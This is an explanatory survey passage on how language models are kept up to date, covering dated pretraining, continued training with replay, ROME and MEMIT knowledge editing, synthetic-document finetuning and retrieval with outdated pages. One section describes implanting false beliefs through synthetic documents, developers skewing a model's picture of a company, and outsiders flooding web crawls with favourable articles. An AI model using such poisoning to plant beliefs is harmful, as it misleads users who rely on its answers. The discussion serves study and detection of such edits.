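| Facts, 2010–2018 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| Facts, 2019–2020 | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| News, 2010–2018 | 30.6 | 32.1 |
| News, 2019–2020 | 27.8 | 29.5 |

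The gains are modest, especially since the undated model had no information about which year a test sentence referred to. But some of the corrected errors were outdated facts about institutions. For the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated model gave Janet Yellen, who had left in February 2018, while the dated model gave Jerome Powell. Neither model could predict changes that came after 2018. The benefit also depended on size, with the years making no real difference to a version with 110 million weights but adding 2.1 points for one with 11 billion.

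Most web text could not get the same treatment. Dhingra and colleagues used only articles with a publication date in the web address or the page's code, which news sites usually provide. Ordinary pages usually come with only a crawl date, and a page that editors have revised for a decade has no single date of writing.

Even a correct publication date can mislead, because an article may describe earlier years. The text itself rarely makes the period clear. Only 3.9% of the sentences in the news collection mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018, and just over half of those mentioned the year of publication. In 2025, Li and colleagues, who assembled the monthly crawls in *TiC-LM*, still listed putting dates on training documents as an idea for future work.

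### Continuing to train on newer text

In continued pretraining, developers resume a finished model's original training with newer text. This takes much less computation than starting again, but the model may forget what it learned before. When Dhingra and colleagues trained their models further on articles from 2019 alone, the models got worse on earlier years. Mixing in old articles helped, especially for the model whose training text was labelled by year. With an even mix of old and new articles, 10,000 further training steps made that model as good as one retrained with labels on everything for 300,000 steps. A statement labelled 2019 conflicts less with one labelled 2015, so the model can learn the new statement without losing the old one.

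*TiC-LM* tested continued pretraining on the general web. Li and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights on a crawl from May 2013, then on 113 later crawls in order, up to July 2024. Each month, a share α of the training text came from the newest crawl. The rest was replay, old text that they spread evenly over the earlier months:

share of each earlier month = (1 − α) / (t − 1)

Here t is the number of crawls so far. With α at one half, the last crawl gets 50% of that month's training and each of the 113 earlier ones gets 0.44%. If all months count equally, α is 1/t and the last crawl gets 0.9%.

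They compared each model's perplexity with that of a model trained from scratch on all the months together:

| Text used for each update | On the month just added | On earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New only | 1.1% lower | 8.5% higher |
| Half new, half old | 0.7% higher | 0.7% higher |
| All months equally | 4.5% higher | 0.1% higher |

The even split was the best compromise. When combined with a gradually shrinking learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller, it did better on almost every web-text measure than seven models retrained from scratch about every two years. The retrained models used 2.6 times as much computation, though they did slightly better on a set of 22 general tasks.

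For a model with outdated beliefs, some forgetting is desirable. Li and colleagues tested models on names in Wikipedia passages, separating facts that had changed from facts that had not. Compared with training on new text only, replay, which mixes in old text, made the models slightly better on the unchanged facts and slightly worse on the changed ones. The differences were about 1% or less, but documentation for two programming libraries showed the same pattern more strongly. Replay helped with NumPy, which dates from 1995, and hurt with PyTorch, which came out in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. An institution that changed recently is more like PyTorch, since much of the old text predates the change. The best amount of old text therefore depends on the subject, but a developer has to choose one mixture for the whole model, or at least for large parts of it.

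New crawls also contain old descriptions. Even without replay, the models often fit a given month of Wikipedia best years after they had trained on that month's crawl. One explanation Li and colleagues offer is that crawlers pick up changes to Wikipedia late. A model updated with the July 2024 crawl may therefore fit an earlier version of an institution's page best. Thomas and colleagues' results also favour using old text more sparingly. However, both studies relied on perplexity, so their results don't show how often an updated model would name the right chief executive. Li and colleagues explain that accuracy tests gave too little signal in models of this size.

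### How ROME and MEMIT change a fact

Knowledge editing is meant to change one answer without general retraining. It has worked better for single facts than for a model's sense of the present. In OLMo 2, no single edit fully shifted that sense.

The best-known early method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where a model retrieves a fact. To do this, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", scrambled the internal representation of the subject's name, and then restored the original activity at one point at a time. Scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle layer at the last part of the name recovered up to 8.7 points.

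They therefore treated part of a middle layer as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of activity that identifies a subject, and the value is the pattern that carries what the model has learned about it. A matrix of weights, W, turns one into the other. To make the key produce a new value v, ROME replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the difference between the value the developer wants from the layer and the value it produces now. C measures how heavily other subjects use each part of the store, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. After the edit, the layer produces exactly v for the chosen key, and the other stored values change as little as possible.

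Suppose a company called Halden Foods replaces its chief executive, Anna Berg, with Paul Okoro. ROME runs the model on about 50 short texts ending in "Halden Foods" and averages the activity to get k. It then searches for a v that makes the model complete "The chief executive of Halden Foods is" with Okoro's name. Finally, it applies the formula.

Real keys and values are long lists of numbers, but a small example shows the arithmetic. Halden's key is (1, 1), where the first number is active for many food companies and the second mainly for Halden. W is (−1, 0), and a negative output makes Berg the more likely answer, while a positive one makes it Okoro. The current output is −1 and the target is +1, so the gap is 2. If other subjects use the first number four times as heavily as the second, C⁻¹k is (0.25, 1) and Λ is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. The new weights are (−0.6, 1.6), which give +1 for Halden.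 The output for another food company with the key (1, 0) moves from −1 to −0.6, although nothing about that company has changed. Without C, it would have moved to 0.

That drift adds up over many edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced a successor called MEMIT, which calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers:

Δ = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

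Δ is the change to one layer's weights, K holds all the new keys, and R holds the gaps between the wanted and current values. MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones, whereas ROME forces each new value to be exact.

"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" reports using a method called MEMIT to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The edited model got 96.7% of them right, and 89.7% when the questions were reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.6%. When the same edits were made one by one with another method, ROME, the model got only 21.0% of the new facts right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

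### Related facts and repeated edits

When Okoro takes over, several other answers should change. Berg no longer runs Halden, Okoro presumably no longer runs his previous firm, and the answer to "Where did Halden's chief executive go to university?" may be different. But the answer to "Who ran Halden in 2019?" should still be Berg. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so a model edited to name Okoro as head of Halden may need a second edit to name Halden when someone asks which company Okoro runs.

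Hase and colleagues built this requirement into their tests. If a model stops treating vipers as vertebrates, it should also stop saying that vipers have brains, but its answer about venom should stay the same. They found that correcting a wrong answer was harder than swapping an answer for a similar alternative, the task that earlier tests had mostly measured. An editing method that worked for one change failed almost completely when they made several in a row. Training the method on sequences of changes restored much of its performance.

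*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, by making many edits one at a time. ROME installed each new fact until the model suddenly broke down. MEMIT lasted longer, but some of its edits failed. Both methods increasingly disturbed facts about neighbouring subjects.

A real model would need far more edits than these tests used. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) turned five months of changes in Wikidata into 506,035 questions, more than 120,000 of them from April 2024. The editing methods performed poorly at this scale. Retrieval could do better, and so could ordinary fine-tuning combined with merging, which blends the weights of several versions of a model. However, the count overstates how fast the world changes, because some of the changes are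 only new database entries, such as the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, the medieval Persian mathematician and poet.

### Correcting answers about real office-holders

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024), in *DyKnow*, started from errors that models actually made. They asked 24 models about 130 facts, including the leaders of countries and large companies, and compared the answers with Wikidata as of December 18, 2023. GPT-4 gave the current answer for 80% of the facts and an outdated one for 13%. For Llama 2, the figures were 51% and 42%. A fact counted as current if the model got it right in any one of three wordings, so users would have seen more outdated answers than these figures suggest.

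The study does not separate changes that happened after a model's training data ended from earlier changes that the model failed to reflect, but one example is clearly of the second kind. GPT-J, released in 2021, gave Real Madrid as Cristiano Ronaldo's club, although he had moved to Juventus in 2018 and the model's training data ran into 2020.

Mousavi and colleagues then tried to correct the outdated answers of four models. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested two methods that leave the weights alone. SERAC stores new facts in a separate memory and decides whether a question matches one of them, while IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. The scores combine success on the original questions and on reworded ones:

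| Model | Outdated facts | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54 | 17% | 33% | 4% | 49% |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | 48 | 4% | 77% | 36% | 18% |
| Mistral Instruct, 7 billion | 41 | 0% | 0% | – | 92% |

Mistral produced no meaningful text after ROME or MEMIT changed its weights. IKE scored high partly because the researchers always gave it the correct new fact.

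The study's first version, *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024), gives separate results for the heads of organisations. MEMIT scored 97% on these in GPT-J, 60% in Llama 2 Chat and 27% in GPT-2, but each figure is based on five to nine facts. Neither version tested whether related answers changed too. The models are also old, and the same method's results varied widely between them, so these scores are weak evidence of how well editing would work on a current model.

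### Fictional news from the 2030s

Tests based on real changes soon stop being useful, because newer models learn the changes in pretraining. Many researchers have therefore invented changes to existing facts, such as moving the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a change contradicts too much of what a model has already learned. For example, the United Kingdom and Europe appear together in 120,340 Wikipedia articles. After edits of this kind, Llama 3.1 answered only 18% of related questions correctly.

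Their own benchmark consists of invented events from 2030 to 2035, so they can't appear in any training data and don't change any facts about the past. The events include a football World Cup, a British general election with fictional party leaders, and a series of natural disasters. Language models drafted them based on real events, and human checkers corrected about a third of the entries, for example where two teams had the same coach. Some questions ask for a single fact, while others require linking several facts or ask about a consequence, such as what a typhoon would do to the local economy.

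Zheng and colleagues compared several ways of adding 542 of these facts to three small models. Some methods put facts in the prompt or searched a network of linked facts, while others, including standard fine-tuning and ROME, changed the weights. They also introduced Synapse, a method that first trains the model on news articles GPT-4.1 writes about the events. Preference training then teaches the model to favour the correct answer over an outdated one, an invented one or a needless refusal. Half of the preference examples come from a general collection, to protect the model's other abilities.

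| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Gemma 3, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | 63.3% | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| Synapse | 73.7% | 64.9% | 79.1% |

Standard fine-tuning averaged only 12%, and the network searches 17%, mostly because the models declined to answer. With facts in the prompt, models scored 91% on single facts but only 33% on consequences. Synapse handled consequences well but often got exact numbers wrong, such as a wind speed. Adding ten relevant facts to the prompt fixed that.

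As a side effect, Llama lost 0.7 points on a test of general knowledge and Olmo lost 3.6. Olmo also became worse at declining unanswerable questions, dropping from 77% to 66%. Zheng and colleagues inserted all the facts at once, so they do not know whether a second round of updates would damage the first.

The benchmark's realism also limits what it can show about old beliefs. The two names in a fact appear together in 1,000 or more Wikipedia articles for fewer than 1% of its facts, so most updates compete with little older text, unlike news of a new chief executive at a famous company. In the study's closest test of such a case, which was smaller, Synapse overwrote 100 real facts with false ones. It answered 77% of new questions about the changes correctly. When the training included only the changed facts, accuracy on questions that should have kept their old answers fell to 10%. Adding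 examples of unchanged facts raised it to 52%, close to the 54% of a version trained on neither kind of example.

### Why a reputation is harder to edit

A company's reputation, unlike the name of its chief executive, has no single correct replacement. Even the invented company's recent pages disagreed about how well it was run. An edit that installs "badly run" makes the model more certain of that answer and erases a real disagreement. MEMIT's definition of an edit rules out two different answers for the same subject and relation, so a developer could not use it to store both views.

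A reputation also rests on many associations. If people stop trusting Halden Foods, the change should affect whether a model recommends its products, how it summarises a complaint against it, and what it tells someone with a job offer from the company. No single sentence contains all of that. ROME may also work against such a change. When it searches for the new value, it penalises any shift in how the model completes "Halden Foods is a", so that the model doesn't start describing the company as a different kind of thing. This safeguard is sensible when the edit replaces the name of the chief executive, but a change in reputation has to alter the general description of the company too.

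Someone who edits one of a model's beliefs can't predict which of its other answers will change. Hase and colleagues changed a small model's beliefs one at a time and mapped which others changed with them. Many of the links made no sense, and a few beliefs affected a large share of the others. An edit that updates a company's reputation should also preserve what the model says about its reputation in 2016, because the old answer is still correct for that year.

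*CounterMoral* (2026) applies editing methods to moral judgements, which, like reputations, have no official record. For ROME, it uses a phrase describing an action as the key, where a factual edit would use a name. But judging an action is a narrower task than describing an institution, so even a successful edit would not show that editing can change a whole reputation.

### Training on synthetic documents

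Whole documents are better suited to updating a reputation, because they can describe a scandal along with its causes and effects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model absorbs the claims in such documents. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, then had a language model turn the account into 40,000 varied documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without the marker and the web pages, the model's answers to unrelated questions tended to mention the claim.

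Training worked much better than direct editing. For example, a model trained on the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME, often installed one aspect of a claim without the rest. A persuasive prompt worked well at first, but the model gave up the claim under pressure.

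Slocum and colleagues challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking what it actually believed. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Beliefs from synthetic documents mostly survived both tests, except when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

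The claims most relevant to within-cutoff lag were false versions of recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson refusing to join the LIV Golf tour in 2022. The synthetic documents overrode the real event even though the model's training text had covered it. A true update should be easier to teach, since other recent text would support it. The results for events after the cutoff are less informative, because the model often accepted the false version before it was trained on the synthetic documents. The study tested only claims that were either true or false, so it does not show whether documents could teach a model that opinion about a company is divided, or in what proportion.

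### Who chooses the new belief

The main risk of this method is that it also works with false claims. A claim that a troubled company is well run sounds plausible and contradicts no basic knowledge, so it resembles the claims that the method implanted most firmly. A developer could use synthetic documents to correct a model's outdated picture of an institution, or to give the model a flattering picture of the developer or a paying customer. The MEMIT paper mentions that companies might use its method to add knowledge about their own products. Even an honest developer would have to decide which critics and supporters to include, which isn't necessary when updating a model about a new chief executive.

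An outsider could try to get the same result by publishing thousands of favourable articles and waiting for a crawler to collect them. The experiment does not show that this would work, because half of its training documents promoted a single claim, while a developer's web data contain trillions of tokens on every subject. But an obscure institution may have only a few hundred pages about it, and the outsider's articles could easily outnumber those.

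Some edits can be detected. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME changes a layer in such a mathematically simple way that someone with access to the weights can find the layer and identify the kind of fact that changed. Beliefs from synthetic documents would probably be harder to detect, because Slocum and colleagues found that the internal representations of plausible claims often resembled those of genuine knowledge. Outsiders could still compare the model's description of a company with descriptions from other developers' models, though a publishing campaign might have influenced those models too.

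## Giving a model newer documents when it answers

Unlike retraining and editing, retrieval does not change a model's weights. One current page can be enough to correct a name, but old pages stay online, and a model that receives both old and new pages may still give the old answer.

### One question from search to answer

Suppose Paul Okoro replaced Anna Berg as chief executive of the invented company Halden Foods in March 2026. In December 2026, a user asks a chatbot, "Who runs Halden Foods?" The model's training text ended in June 2025, so it has learned only Berg's name.

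The chatbot first decides whether to search. If it doesn't, it will probably answer "Anna Berg". If it does, outdated information can affect the wording of its query. A model that treats 2025 as the current year may search for "Halden Foods CEO 2025", and one that is confident that Berg is CEO may include her name. Both queries favour pages from before the handover.

Next, the search software ranks the pages it finds. Many systems turn the query and each page into a list of numbers, then rank the pages by how similar their lists are to the query's. This method is poor at telling old pages from new ones. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy, and the same would be true of two pages that differ only in the chief executive's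 name. If Berg held the job for years, pages that name her may fill most of the top places.

Finally, the model reads the pages and writes an answer. It may choose the wrong name, credit Okoro with Berg's achievements, or treat a page from 2026 as fiction, as Gemini 3 sometimes did.

### Which step fails most often

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested models on 144 questions with fast-changing answers. These are some of the results:

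| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3.8, 27 billion weights | 16.7% | 40.3% |

Scores would be higher on everyday questions, because 64 of the 144 test questions came from a set that its writers had revised until leading models failed. Scores also depend heavily on the quality of the search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1% with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0% and 36.1% with two outside search tools, both worse than its score with no search.

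To find out which step had failed, Hu and colleagues checked whether each search had returned the necessary information. They then gave the model only the correct pages and asked the question again. If it answered correctly, they put the other search results back to see whether those caused the error. They set aside apparent errors that were due to faults in the answer key, most of which were outdated answers.

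Of the remaining failures, 16 of GPT-5.4's 18 and all 26 of Gemini's involved a problem using the pages the search had returned. Only 5 of GPT-5.4's and 6 of Gemini's involved a bad query or missing pages. (One failure could involve both kinds of problem.) With so few failures the proportions are rough, but the difference is too large for chance to explain. Usually the model could answer from the correct pages alone but went wrong when other pages were included.

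### When a document contradicts the model's memory

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a supplied document and what the model learned in training. In the simplest experiments, researchers give the model a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask it for the capital. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran this test on 31 open models and added other subjects, including companies' founders and headquarters.

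Larger models gave the remembered answer more often, although the pattern varied between model families. Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the likelihood of a remembered answer by an average of 13 percentage points in Qwen 3 models but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3. Rewording the question could shift the result by as much as 95 points in a single model. Every model followed the false claim more often when a fluent passage supported it than when it appeared as a single sentence.

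This sensitivity makes it hard to tell whether newer models follow supplied text more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier experiments and attributes the gap between two of them to the quality of the evidence. In a 2021 experiment that swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time. In a 2024 experiment that used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. But in a 2022 experiment, models given 50 to 100 passages already gave the remembered answer less than 3.6% of the time. Recent models can still be very easy to mislead. On questions that GPT-5.2 should have answered from memory, a plausible but conflicting text cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%.

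A false capital is also a poor substitute for an outdated fact. A good model should reject London but accept Okoro, even though both contradict what it learned. Ahmed and colleagues instead used real documents covering 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They took questions that a model had answered correctly by itself and asked them again with one outdated document. A Llama model then got 30% of its questions wrong, and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When the instructions also told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

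GPT-5.5 did no better in a smaller test, where an outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. But current documents had the intended effect in 97 to 100% of trials with four open models. Because these models usually follow the text they are given, retrieval is useful when the text is current but harmful when it is old.

### Old and current pages together

A search for Halden's chief executive would probably return both outdated and current pages. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this situation by comparing successive monthly copies of Wikipedia and writing questions about the facts that had changed. They gave three models a current passage along with outdated passages and passages on a similar subject that contained no answer.

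The table compares inputs of three passages, one of which is always current. The inputs differ only in whether one of the other two passages is outdated or merely unhelpful. The models declined to answer the remaining questions.

| Model | No outdated passage: right | Wrong | One outdated passage: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
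| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

Adding one outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 23 points, even though the input always contained the right answer. When a search returned only the outdated passage, the models gave more wrong answers than when it returned neither the outdated passage nor the current one, because with neither they often answered that they didn't know.

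An agent's stored notes can cause the same problem. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), replacing an unrelated note with an obsolete version of the relevant one lowered the accuracy of both models tested. Every answer that changed from right to wrong gave the obsolete value.

Newer models seem to cope better with pages that are merely old. Hu and colleagues gave two of them the correct pages for the 144 questions and then added several kinds of misleading page:

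| Pages added to the correct ones | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen 3.8, 27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 70.1% |
| Outdated | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6% | 61.8% |
| Outdated, off-target and deceptive | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% | 34.7% |

An off-target page gives a true answer to a slightly different question. For Halden, it could be a recent article about the head of its Danish subsidiary. The deceptive pages were old ones with new dates, or copies of correct pages with a name changed. The drop of about 6 points from outdated pages is smaller than the drop in the older models, but the questions were different and much harder, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much models have improved.

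### What ranking by date gains and loses

An obvious remedy is to rank newer pages higher. Ouyang and colleagues tried this on a search engine that held both current and past versions of Wikipedia articles. They counted how often the top five results included each kind:

| Ranking | Current version in top five | Outdated version in top five |
|---|---|---|
| By relevance | 87% | 88% |
| By relevance and date | 70% | 50% |

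Using the date removed many outdated pages, but it also raised the share of searches that missed the current page from 13% to 30%.

Their method, called Gaussian decay, lowers a page's score as it gets older. One way to write it is:

score = relevance × 0.5^((age / s)²)

Here s is the age at which a page loses half its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is two years and that Berg never left Halden. The company's announcement of her appointment is three years old but still correct, and its relevance is 0.9. Its score is 0.9 × 0.21 = 0.19. A blog post from yesterday repeats a rumour that she has resigned. Its relevance is 0.4, but because it is so recent, its score stays close to 0.4 and it ranks first. A larger s would raise the announcement's score, but it would also raise the scores of old pages in cases where the chief executive has changed.

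Dates are also easy to get wrong or to fake. A website may give an old article today's date after correcting a typo, or republish it to attract readers. Hu and colleagues found that in earlier tests nearly all the misleading pages were older than the correct ones, so a model could do well just by choosing the newest page. When they swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. Swapping the web domains of correct and deceptive pages lowered it by 23.6 points. The models evidently relied more on dates and domains than on comparing the pages' contents.

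Combining a document's date with other evidence gives modest gains. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by relevance, date and signs that something had replaced them. The share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents then fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, provided that the dates were accurate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes VersionRAG, a system that tracks which documents are new versions of others. VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of a set of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. Tracking versions suits manuals and company policies, but it would help less with news, since an article about Okoro isn't a new version of an article about Berg.

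Even after the ranking, the order of the passages in the input affects accuracy. When Ouyang and colleagues put the newest of three passages first, the largest Llama model answered 88% of the questions correctly, against 74% with the newest last. The small Qwen model did better with the newest last, answering 64% correctly, against 41% with the newest first. A developer would have to test the order on each model.

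### Dates and instructions in the prompt

Putting today's date in a model's standing instructions lets the model compare it with a page's date, but doesn't ensure that it will. Ouyang and colleagues had given the models the current date and the date of each document, and had told them to prioritise the newest information, but the losses from outdated passages still occurred. Even when shown both the outdated and current versions, the smaller Llama model recognised outdated information as outdated only 58.5% of the time, and Qwen only 41.3%.

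Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of dates on 50 of their reversals. They showed a model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. With dates alone, the models' answers changed little. When the input also specified when the old information stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

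A note that Berg's term ended in March 2026 shows that she no longer has the job, which can't be determined from a 2023 page that names her. But a person or program has to find out about the handover before adding the note.

A developer can tell a model to search before naming any current office-holder, which removes the need to decide case by case whether to search. The rule won't help if the model fails to recognize that a request depends on who holds an office, such as when a user asks for a letter addressed to Halden's chief executive. Telling the model simply to trust the pages it finds can also make its answers worse, as the results with outdated documents show.

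Telling the model to check the pages is safer. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini judge each page's relevance and reliability, and discard those that failed, before answering. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 57.6% on the set with deceptive pages but fell by 2 to 3 points on the sets without them, probably because the model discarded some useful pages.

### Correcting the stored documents with ERASE

A company that runs its own document store can deal with old information before anyone asks a question. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ERASE, a method that updates existing entries whenever a new document arrives.

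In the main example for ERASE, the store contains the statement that Queen Elizabeth II is head of state of Scotland. A new article reports that the Queen has died and that her son is now King Charles III. Ordinary retrieval would add the article and leave the old statement in place, so a later question about Scotland could bring up the wrong monarch. ERASE first finds the stored statements most similar to the article. A language model then classifies each one as supported, contradicted or unaffected by the article. It marks contradicted statements as false from the article's date or rewrites them, in this case with Charles as head of state. It then extracts new facts from the article and adds them to the store.

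Li and colleagues tested ERASE on 1,149 news articles in date order and on artificial conversations between people whose jobs and hobbies changed. They report that it beat ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 points with a Mixtral model and by 6 to 10 with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Adding ERASE to Self-RAG, a more advanced form of retrieval in which the model critiques what it finds, raised accuracy on the news questions from 36.8% to 47.9%.

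The conversations show where the gains come from. These are Llama 3's results when the speakers mentioned each change directly:

| Times the fact had changed | Ordinary retrieval | Separate facts, never edited | ERASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| Once | 57.8% | 62.6% | 65.3% |
| Twice or more | 55.2% | 62.0% | 65.2% |

More than half of the improvement came from storing short, separate facts instead of long passages, and editing those facts added about 3 points. Editing mattered more for Mixtral, adding 5 to 8 points. On facts that hadn't changed, both models did slightly worse than they did with ordinary retrieval, because the model lost some details when it broke the text into separate statements.

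ERASE had little success with changes that nobody mentioned directly, such as a speaker having different colleagues after starting a new job. It did no better on these changes than storing facts without editing them. The Scottish example is one of them, since the article about Charles doesn't mention Scotland. ERASE often missed some of the statements that a new document affected, and these fairly small models were poor at working out the consequences.

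Updating the store uses many tokens. In the conversation test, adding one document took about 42,000, as many as answering 25 questions. That is reasonable for a staff handbook that people consult every day, but not for millions of web pages that hardly anyone will ask about. A false article could also corrupt many correct statements at once, so it is safer to keep old statements and mark them as inactive, with their sources and dates, as *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* recommends. The model can then still use the store to answer who was head of state in 2019, and a person can undo a bad edit.

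### A rule for when to search

Searching takes time and money, and it can bring in misleading pages, so a chatbot shouldn't search for everything. A simple rule compares the cost of a search with the expected cost of an outdated answer. If an office changes hands at a steady average rate of λ times a year, the chance of at least one change in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

For Halden, suppose the rate is 0.2, or one new chief executive every five years. The question arrives 18 months after the training text ended, so λt is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and P is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. The chatbot should search when

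P × cost of an error > cost of searching

If a search costs the equivalent of 2 cents in fees and waiting time, and a wrong name costs the user 50 cents, the expected cost of not searching is 13 cents and the chatbot should search. If the name is for a casual quiz and an error costs only 5 cents, the expected cost is 1.3 cents and the chatbot can answer from memory. When an error costs 50 cents, searching becomes worthwhile about two and a half months after the training text ends. For a monarchy with a new monarch every 50 years, searching would become worthwhile after about two years.

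The rule assumes that the model's answer was correct when its training text ended. Because of within-cutoff lag, it may not have been. If there is a chance q that the answer was already outdated, the total chance is

P = 1 − (1 − q) × e^(−λt)

With q at 20%, Halden's figure rises from 26% to 41%. Using the stated cutoff alone would therefore lead to too few searches.

The rule also assumes that a search always produces the right answer. A fuller version subtracts the damage that searches do:

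net benefit = cost of an error × (P × share of outdated answers corrected − (1 − P) × share of correct answers spoiled) − cost of searching

If P is again 26%, a search tool that corrects 90% of outdated answers and spoils 5% of correct ones prevents a net 20 or so errors per 100 questions. A tool that corrects 50% and spoils 20% causes about two more errors than it prevents, so it would do harm even if it were free. Something similar may have happened when GPT-5.4 used outside search tools.

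Estimating the rate of change is harder than applying the formula. *How often do Answers Change?* tested six models on sorting questions into twelve classes by how often their answers change, from within an hour to never. The best model chose the right class 52% of the time, and either the right class or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. The labels are imperfect too, since a language model produced them and human annotators agreed with 76% of a sample.

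Many rates of change also vary over time. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change every few hours during the Games and not at all between them. When the same question was paired with two situations that called for different classes, the best model got both right only 15% of the time. Elected offices are likely to change on known dates and unlikely to change in between, so a calendar of elections would work better than an average rate. The wording of a question can also be a reason to search. If a user mentions Halden's "new chief executive", the chance of a change is well above 26%. Developers with access to the weights could add the score from a probe.

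### Why reputations fit the rule less well

The formula counts separate changes, so it doesn't suit gradual ones. If trust in Halden falls by a few points a year, the model's description gets slightly worse every month. A better rule would estimate how far opinion has probably moved and search when the movement is large enough to affect the user's decision. Suppose public trust typically moves by 5 points out of 100 in a year, in either direction. If the movements are independent, the typical movement after 18 months is 5 × √1.5, or about 6 points. That may not matter to someone buying a packet of biscuits, but it could matter to someone deciding whether to work at Halden. A scandal can move opinion by 30 points in a week, though, so a rule based on an average rate would miss the cases that matter most.

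Finding out a reputation also requires reading more pages than finding a name. In a study of celebrities' reputations, Tsuchida and colleagues asked Microsoft Copilot to read 20 web pages about each person, but it read only two or three. They gave GPT-4o material from all 20 pages. For the five celebrities with scandals whom both systems judged, GPT-4o's judgements of their conduct were right 89% of the time on average, and Copilot's just under 70%. The two systems judged different lists of topics, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap. Reading more pages also took about ten minutes per person instead of a few seconds, and that delay counts against searching in the rule.

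Models also need to handle disagreements about opinion differently from disagreements about fact. If two pages name different chief executives, the model should choose the current one, but if two recent pages disagree about whether Halden is well run, it should report both views. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with an ordinary prompt and found that it responded appropriately in 74% of cases where one source was outdated or false, but in only 36% of cases where the sources gave different opinions. When the researchers told the model which kind of disagreement it faced, the second figure rose to 88%.

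Ranking by date can make this worse, because the newest pages about a company may all concern one event. A search would return mostly criticism the day after a product recall, or mostly praise the day after a big donation. When the question is about reputation, it would be better for the chatbot to collect pages from several months and different kinds of source, and to say what period its answer covers.
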